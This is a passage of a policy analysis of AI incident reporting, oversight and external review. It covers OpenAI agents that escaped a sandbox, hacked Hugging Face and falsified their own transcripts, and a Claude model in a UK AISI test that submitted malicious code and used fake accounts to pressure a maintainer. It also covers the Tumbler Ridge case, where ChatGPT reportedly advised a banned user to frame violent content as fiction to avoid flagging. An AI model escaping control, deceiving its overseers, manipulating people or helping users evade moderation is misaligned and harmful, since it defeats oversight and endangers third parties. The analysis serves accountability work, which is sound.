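Nobody has reported a death or an injury from the break-in, which rules out two of California's categories. The agents plainly escaped OpenAI's control, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Stolen weights would not have counted without a death or injury either. Legislators seem to have chosen this limit deliberately. A California Assembly analysis lists an amendment to the bill that restricted some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

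The catastrophic harm category fits part of what happened. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists. But the damage was far below the scale in the definition. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has "materialised" only when the catastrophe happens, though a lawyer could argue that any harm counts if it came from a risk that might have produced a catastrophe.

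The deception category needs no injury, so it is the closest fit. It raises three questions.

One question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. They falsified records of their own actions, which sounds like deception, but they were trying to mislead a scorer that they imagined would read those records. A scorer that marks a test is not obviously a control or a monitor. But OpenAI's staff and safety monitors also rely on transcripts, so falsifying them could mislead both.

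The law's exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. It covers only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on the software in its tasks, and OpenAI did not set up the test to see whether agents would falsify their transcripts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is broader than the law's wording.

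The last question, whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest. Under the law, the deception itself must demonstrate that risk, and the falsified passages were small and had no effect on the test result. Hundreds of agents had cooperated to break into another company, which seems to show that a larger attack is possible, but most of that evidence comes from the hacking.

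The official who told legislators that the breach did not meet the threshold therefore had a reasonable case, but the opposite finding would have been reasonable too. OpenAI had good reason to report the breach either way, because an unnecessary report would have taken some staff time and stayed out of the public record, while a missing one could have left the state without details it needed. OpenAI reasoned the same way when it applied safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without proof that the model was dangerous.

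The EU code might have given a clearer answer, since it names serious cybersecurity breaches and does not require an injury. But most of the activity came from a research model never intended for release, which complicates the answer. According to Redwood Research, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem before July. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service to communicate and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

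A week later the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the message board, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security tools flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, but staff did not find evidence connecting the company's agents with the break-in until 20 July. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this was about a week after the breach.

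If the break-in was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline was 4 August. New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July if it had been in force. But the strongest evidence of deception is in the transcripts, and METR's team didn't arrive until 29 July. If OpenAI learned about the falsified passages only then, it could argue that California's deadline should be counted from that date, which would make it 13 August.

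The opposite argument is that OpenAI knew enough in June. This would be a serious question in a similar case under New York's wording, which refers to facts that the developer has learned. Neither state's reporting section specifies whose knowledge counts. If one team has seen the message board and another has found the security flaw, a company may have all the facts needed for a reasonable belief even though no employee holds that belief.

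OpenAI has since said that it is writing severity levels for misaligned behaviour, which will determine when staff must escalate a case and how the company responds. It is also clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. These changes should help the right person see the facts sooner. They could also make a legal deadline start running sooner, which gives a company a small incentive to leave such rules vague.

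### What OpenAI called it and whom it told

OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" in its first public statement, on 21 July. By 26 August it was calling the event a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Neither phrase has a legal meaning, and a company can use strong language in public while maintaining that the law doesn't require a report.

It is less clear what OpenAI told the authorities. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether the company had disclosed the matter to federal agencies. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Hugging Face said it had itself reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

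None of these statements shows whether OpenAI filed an incident report with California's Office of Emergency Services. The office will begin publishing annual summaries in 2027, but the law requires it to combine the information and remove names, so the public may never find out.

California could also have learned about the event from the summaries that large developers must send the office, normally every three months. These cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of models. They are confidential too, but they don't depend on anyone finding that a critical safety incident has occurred. There may be many other events to classify. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

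### A Claude model and a real software project

The second event of July 2026 began in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute said no harm resulted.

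The model did not attack less often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. This weakens the excuse that it thought the maintainer was fictional. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to situations they believe are real.

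Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The test had run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's judgment is consistent with the institute's statement about harm, which described the result rather than the model's behaviour. The incident would rank near the bottom of a scale based on results, but much higher on one based on the model's conduct.

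California's definition would probably exclude the event. Nobody was injured, and the model deceived the maintainer, while the law's deception category covers only deception of the developer, Anthropic. Under this rule, a much smaller lie to the developer may come closer to qualifying than a lie told to a stranger to get malicious code accepted.

The case also shows how much the law relies on developers to report incidents. A government institute ran the test and had the records, but Anthropic, as the model's developer, would have to report an incident involving a frontier model.

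### Machines that classify incidents

Public databases record many events that no law requires a company to report. The AI Incident Database has an entry that collects news articles about the Hugging Face break-in. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to help write its entries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the event to a malfunction that led directly to a cyberattack on Hugging Face's infrastructure. The OECD cautions that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views.

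*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that classifies everything in the AI Incident Database. A language model first reads the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns a type of risk. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of harm in each of ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and damage to infrastructure. For this step it receives only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes.

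The ratings are meant for comparisons within a category, so a financial loss with a high score is not necessarily as bad as a physical harm with the same score. The tool also records a short reason and a confidence rating for each decision.

Spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents were rated one or two points higher or lower in severity than a person would rate them. A few were much further off, sometimes because the original reports were thin or inconsistent. Mylius found more disagreement in categories that depend on interpreting words, such as civil rights, than in those that depend on numbers. A one-point error may not matter to a researcher looking for broad trends, though Mylius advised treating even those trends as illustrative. It would matter a great deal if a regulator investigated only incidents above a certain score.

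Mylius doesn't describe anyone who settles disagreements between the tool and a person. Readers can inspect the tool's reasons and find its mistakes, but its rating stands unless somebody does.

Allmendinger and colleagues gave people a clearer role. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. They wrote their coding rules before they started, and counted each harmful event or continuing episode, along with any later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident. For the OECD's entries, which come from news reports, they first checked that harm had occurred and that an AI system had contributed to it.

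The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then gave every incident four labels: the type of risk; who suffered the harm; whether the harm arose from the system's abilities, its interaction with people or its wider effects on society; and which organisations had provided or used the system. It had to support each label with a quotation and an explanation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents.

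On 100 incidents, the larger model's labels agreed very closely with a human coder's, with a kappa of 0.92. The two models agreed well with each other on the type of risk, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.90 over three runs, but less on which organisation had used the system, where kappa fell as low as 0.66. This label can be difficult to assign even when the facts are clear. In one incident, hackers had exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, and the AI Incident Database listed the hackers as deployers alongside the company. Allmendinger and colleagues used the EU Act's definition of a deployer instead of the database's labels.

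People resolved the disagreements between the two models, but roughly nine in ten incidents were classified by only one model, so no disagreement could arise. The two models also come from the same company and may share some mistakes, which comparing them would not reveal. The human check on 100 incidents is therefore better evidence, although it tested labels such as the type of risk and not the finding that a legal definition applied.

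These tools could help a regulator notice events that a company had decided not to report, but only after someone had made them public. Companies rarely disclose such events in their filings to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents and found that the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent.

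## A flagged user and the decision not to call the police

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell any outside authority at the time. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal made the ban public later that month.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

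An automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account for breaking the rules. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had not told the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public. By then she had killed her mother and half-brother at home, five children and one adult at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI gave details of both accounts to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to Gulf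 News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

### What the conversations contained

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (September 2026) gives the fullest description of the conversations. The reporter reviewed material from the chat history and spoke to three anonymous sources.

Van Rootselaar used the first account to discuss violence, including a mass shooting at a shopping mall. On the second account, she told ChatGPT about the ban. She said she had named a famous real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed the scenario hadn't been real. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI would flag such content and advised her to present it as fiction. She kept discussing weapons and mass killing for eight months, until the day of the attack.

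OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions, but the public may soon be able to check the report against the chat logs. On 3 December, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the logs secret, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the police investigation, a US law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons.

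Fuller versions of the lawsuits against OpenAI are due to become public on 8 December. The complete logs will take longer because the two sides must first discuss what to redact, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

### Who decided

The logs should show what OpenAI's staff could have read in June 2025, but they won't show who decided against a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers declined, according to a summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral.

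Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed seven of the victims' lawsuits on 29 April, alleges that a specialised safety team found a credible and specific threat against real people. It also alleges that the company's leaders overruled the team's recommendation to tell the police.

Students, teachers and a principal filed thirty more suits on 2 September. According to WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the suits blame OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics. One complaint alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it first-hand.

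British Columbia sued on 21 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province's complaint also alleges that reviewers recommended a referral and that leaders turned it down, citing a "higher threshold". The suits agree on this, but that adds little to the evidence because they may all rely on the same newspaper report.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the referral decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and denied that political or public relations concerns had influenced the decision. But in the statements quoted by WXXI News and The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), Kwon did not name the person who made the decision or deny that investigators had recommended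 a referral.

The remedy depends on who that person was. OpenAI needs someone else to make the decision if a manager with no training in assessing threats overruled people who had it, but a clearer criterion if equally qualified people read the same messages and disagreed. The newspaper report fits either explanation.

### What changed in the criterion

OpenAI has described its test for calling the police in several ways. An April article in Mother Jones (2026) reproduced the policy that the company published two months after the ban. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported the company's first statement after the shooting.

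| Source of the wording | What OpenAI looks for | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "may refer" the case |
| Statement on the June decision, February 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" | Refers the case |
| Letter on the June decision, February 2026 | "credible and imminent planning" | Refers the case |
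| Policy, April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | "we notify law enforcement" |

The April policy no longer says that the harm must be serious or physical, and it drops the word "may". OpenAI may have changed its internal rule, or it may only have summarised the same rule more loosely.

The flexible criteria described in O'Leary's letter are a clearer change. They don't require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health, behaviour and policing helped refine them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the revised criteria.

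It is hard to tell whether this changed the rule or only how reviewers read it. The internal text may have required a target, a means and a time, in which case OpenAI changed the rule by dropping them. Or it may have said only "credible and imminent", and reviewers had treated the other three as a checklist. The public wording slightly favours the second explanation, since the April policy still uses both "credible" and "imminent".

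Mother Jones's reporting on the first account suggests that "imminent" was the main obstacle. Van Rootselaar had named a target and was writing about guns, so the missing detail was probably a date. Reviewers may also have doubted that the threat was credible, if they took the scenario for fiction. But even a reviewer who believed every word might have seen no sign that an attack was close.

That finding may have been accurate. The attack was eight months away, and she carried it out at a school instead of a mall. OpenAI could therefore refer the same file today only by interpreting "imminent" less strictly. O'Leary's letter describes cases with a "potential risk of imminent violence", which is much easier to establish than an imminent risk. Someone absorbed in mass shootings might act next week, next year or never, and the looser phrase could cover all three cases.

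OpenAI has also brought experts into difficult cases, but neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April policy gives them the final decision. If the allegations in the lawsuits are true, trained staff recommended a referral in 2025 and were overruled. More advice would not prevent a repeat unless the person making the final decision had to follow it, or at least record the reasons for rejecting it.

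OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company now knows what Van Rootselaar did. A fairer test would have reviewers apply the revised criteria to the other accounts that OpenAI banned for violence in 2025, without knowing what had become of the users. OpenAI could publish how many accounts the reviewers would refer, which would also show how far it had lowered its threshold for referral.

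O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the work with experts on the revision had begun "several months ago", so some of it probably came before the shooting. A company that lowers its reporting threshold has good reason to review recent cases that fell just short of the old one. If the looser criteria were in use by the winter, reviewers could have applied them to accounts they had already banned, including Van Rootselaar's. The letter doesn't mention any such review.

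### After the ban

Van Rootselaar could tell from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, but the ban did not alert anyone who could have checked on her. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the company seemed to be limiting its risk, and would rather "cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot". A specialist in threat assessment, who judges whether people may become violent, said that people often get around a ban and continue. One person had used a chatbot to write threats and then sent them to victims from at least ten email accounts.

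British Columbia's complaint says OpenAI had the user's name, email and IP addresses, and approximate location for both accounts. If enough of these details matched, software could have connected the accounts without reading any messages. Lawyers for the families also allege that when OpenAI closes an account for dangerous behaviour, it tells the user how to resume using the service.

Missing the second account may have been a more serious failure than the June decision. In June 2025, reviewers had several days of violent scenarios to assess. By January 2026, a reviewer who connected the accounts could have seen that the user had returned after a ban, received advice from ChatGPT on avoiding another ban, and continued for months to write about killing people. That history would have made the decision to call the police much easier.

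Leaving the first account open so that staff could watch it would also have been dangerous, because ChatGPT might have kept helping her. But OpenAI could have closed the account and treated any return as new evidence. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting repeat violators, prioritizing the most dangerous, and would periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence.

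A human reviewer may also reverse a restriction that was right. In another of its suits, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged a man for "mass casualty weapons" and that a reviewer later restored his account. His former partner says he used ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her.

### The case against reporting more users

OpenAI said after the shooting that it avoids calling the police too readily because an unannounced visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. These are serious reasons. The police may arrive armed at the home of someone who was writing a novel, or who was angry and had nobody else to tell. People who expect ChatGPT to report them may also stop describing violent thoughts to it, including some who might have accepted its suggestion to get help.

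According to Tom's Hardware, the privacy policy that applied to Canadian users in June 2025 let OpenAI choose whether to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations, so the remaining privacy question was whether the police should learn about them too.

A low bar for police referrals is a problem at ChatGPT's scale. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when Mother Jones published its April article. If OpenAI referred one user in 100,000 each year, police would receive about 8,000 reports. Because real attackers are rare, most of those reports would probably concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. Michael German, a former FBI agent who works on civil liberties, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms".

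The families' lawyers claim that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". But according to Mother Jones, the Journal reported that company leaders met in the summer of 2025 to examine about ten cases. The two numbers may refer to different groups, such as all users who write about violence and the few whose files reach the leadership. Reporting all ten cases would probably not have overwhelmed the police.

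German also pointed out that the police sometimes respond badly to the reports they get. British Columbia says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Perhaps it could, but the authorities had already received several warnings. Van Rootselaar had been hospitalized involuntarily, and the police had come to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they had also taken guns from the home and later returned them, although they said she did not use those guns in the attack.

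If reports often fail to prevent attacks, the company needs stronger evidence to justify risking a false report. In the earlier example, missing a real threat was nine times as bad as a needless police visit, so the threshold for calling was a 10 per cent chance that the threat was real. That assumes every call about a real threat prevents the attack. If only one in three did, the threshold would rise to 25 per cent.

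On the other hand, the earlier warnings might have made a report from OpenAI more useful. A reviewer in California saw only a stranger describing a shooting. An officer who could look up the fire, the hospital stays and the confiscated guns would have seen a much more worrying pattern. Threat assessment depends on combining information like this, and each person who has only one piece may reasonably think it proves nothing.

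Chatbot companies also hold partial evidence that nobody else can see. Only OpenAI could read Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, though other people could have noticed and reported some of the other signs she left online, including a simulated mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox.

Hindsight makes the June decision look easier than it was. The public knows about this account because its owner killed people, and knows nothing about users who wrote similar things and harmed nobody. If there were 500 such users, declining to call the police, as happened with Van Rootselaar, would have been the right choice in all 500 cases. But hindsight can't explain why some employees reportedly wanted to call the police before anyone knew how the case would end.

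### Warnings that do less harm

Much of the argument about thresholds assumes that a report sends officers to someone's door. A threat assessment team, which usually combines mental health and police expertise, could instead begin by checking records and speaking to people who know the user. If such a check did a tenth as much harm to an innocent person as a police visit, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. OpenAI could then justify reporting much less certain cases.

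O'Leary promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, which should get information to them faster. Whether the response is also gentler depends on who receives the report and what they do with it. OpenAI controls neither, so it needs to know how the police in each place respond before it can set a sensible threshold for reporting users. A person familiar with OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that the triggers for referral can vary with the rules in different countries.

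OpenAI can also warn people other than the police. If it sees possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, it may notify the parent. In April it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. These warnings are probably better suited to self-harm than to violence against others, because the person warned may be a target, like Van Rootselaar's mother, who was one of her first victims.

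Self-harm and violence against others are hard to separate. Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But many mass shooters are suicidal, and Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts. A reviewer who sees such a user mainly as a self-harm risk may protect the user's privacy even when the same messages are also evidence of danger to others.

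Lowering the threshold also has no effect on conversations the company doesn't examine. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans, whose terms largely prevent OpenAI from seeing their conversations. The company reserves the right to monitor them for safety, but an AI industry source told Mother Jones that such accounts are often "just a total blind spot". A threat assessment specialist had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which were about possible violence at work.

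### Reporting duties and the lawsuits

After the shooting, Canadian authorities vowed to require technology companies to report threats on their platforms. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wrote to the federal government again in September, asking it to change the Criminal Code, according to CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). Sharma wanted a clearer way to hold people and companies accountable for what their AI systems do. This differs from a duty to report, because a company that told the police about every dangerous user could still break a rule against chatbots that encourage crime.

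Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticised letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty to report would take some of the decision away from managers who worry about the company's image. But if the law penalised companies only for failing to report, they would report whenever they were in doubt, and the police would have to sort the serious threats from the rest, as company reviewers do now.

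Legislators would need to know how many users companies already refer. O'Leary promised to work with Canada on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but neither that letter nor OpenAI's April policy gives a figure. A total would be more useful if OpenAI also published how many cases reviewers considered and rejected, and what the police found when they followed up. Without that information, a rise in referrals could mean that OpenAI was identifying more dangerous people or only reporting more harmless ones.

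The RCMP is still investigating the shooting. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will consider AI's role, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). In September, the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over records of Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT.

OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the families' lawsuits as well. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company argued in a motion to dismiss that the victims, police officers, mental health providers and much of the evidence about causes are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province replied in its own case on 9 November that the most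 important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States.

Both sides have a point, because the suits raise two questions and the best evidence on each is in a different country. The Canadian witnesses know most about whether a call would have stopped Van Rootselaar. The records in the United States are the best evidence of who turned down the referral and why. A Canadian court would also probably award much smaller damages, according to Gulf News.

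## Appeals and outside review

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are asking courts to examine a decision OpenAI made in June 2025. Some decisions can be reviewed sooner, without a court. A banned user can appeal, and outside experts can check a company's claim that its models are safe enough.

### Appeals under European law

OpenAI decides appeals against its own bans. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, also lets companies handle complaints about their own decisions. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to offer a free complaints system for at least six months after they remove a post or suspend an account. Software can remove a post on its own, but if the user complains, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it solely by automated means.

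Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide and charges the user little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but the body can't force it to accept the result. Platforms must publish how many disputes went to these bodies, the outcomes, and how often they carried out the bodies' decisions.

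According to the European Commission, the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so this rate can't be applied to all removals. The bodies also depend on platforms for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, has ruled for users by default when a platform failed to supply the disputed post, which overturns the platform's decision without a finding that it was wrong.

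These rules may not help someone who loses a ChatGPT account, because they apply to services that store information for users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that description well.

### A cartoon of the Colombian police

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an outside appeals body, the Oversight Board. Users can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's internal appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear. It sees the post and Meta's explanation of its decision, questions the company and invites public comments. It then publishes its decision with reasons. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

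One of its cases began in September 2020, when a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a man. In January 2022 Meta's software removed the post because it matched an image in a bank of forbidden pictures. A human reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to the bank, and the software then removed copies of it from many accounts.

After Meta removed copies of the cartoon, 215 users appealed, and 98 per cent of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank, so the software could keep removing it. Meta took the image out and restored the post, along with other copies, only after the Board selected the case. In September 2022 the Board formally overturned the removal. It recommended that Meta reassess any banked image when users often win appeals against its removal.

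Appeals reversed about 210 removals but didn't correct the mistake that caused them. OpenAI also uses hash-matching to find known files, so it could make the same kind of mistake. To prevent this, someone has to compare appeal results and trace repeated reversals to their source.

Few users who appeal to the Board get a hearing. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, about 90 per cent of which overturned Meta's original decision. Because the Board picks difficult and important cases, that rate is weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong in general.

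### When Anthropic must ask an outsider

A banned user knows about the ban and has a reason to contest it. If a company underrates a dangerous model, there may be nobody outside the company who knows about the mistake and can complain, so someone other than an affected party has to start the review.

Under its current policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. Redactions count as significant if they would prevent a reader from meaningfully assessing whether to agree with the company. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that finding.

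A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the mistake also removes the requirement for an outside review. This is a serious weakness, because that classification is the one that most needs outside checking.

The Trust can partly make up for it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request a review whatever the model's rating. They can also ask for a private review, in which case the public might never learn if the reviewer disagreed.

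Reviewers see nearly everything in the report, since Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the report's reasoning and conclusions, and the redactions in the public version. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

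Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days of receiving it. The comments may arrive more than a month after the Board and the Trust first see the report. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and says it may require this later.

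### What METR's reviews changed

METR's reviews of several Anthropic reports provide some evidence of what outside review achieves. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim of very little risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

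METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic may have been right partly by luck, and a reader who looked only at the conclusion would have missed that.

METR published a second review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on the same model. Outside criticism seems to have improved Anthropic's written arguments, but there is no public sign that it changed a decision about the model, which was already in use.

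The reviews of the next Risk Report also took a long time. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) dates the 186-page report to 14 August. METR published its review of the section on misalignment 67 days after that date and its review of the section on automated research 83 days after it. The 30-day target runs from when the reviewer receives the report, so these dates don't prove that METR missed it, but they show how long the public may have to wait for a review.

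The misalignment review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that its feedback did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring, but a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more gently from the start.

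METR had much more non-public data for the review of automated research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

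Outside review is supposed to reveal disagreements like this one. Anthropic's review procedure does not require the company to change a classification that a reviewer disputes, or even to reply.

### METR moves in

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement, with the outside evaluator METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures.

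Anthropic's staff can share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This could matter more than access to documents, because a reviewer who talks to engineers every week may hear about a failed test that the drafters left out of the finished report.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

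Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a third level between these two, for evaluators who would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without permission, but wouldn't have an employee's access.

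Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, because METR's *Updates* page mentions two security incidents there in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public AI models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

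Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admitted that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order it to do anything. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that AI companies choose their own reviewers.

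### OpenAI's embedded assessors

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements offer less than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised independent evaluators in September.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place six researchers inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including one about whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers will see relevant code, data and training results and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

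The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI approves which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

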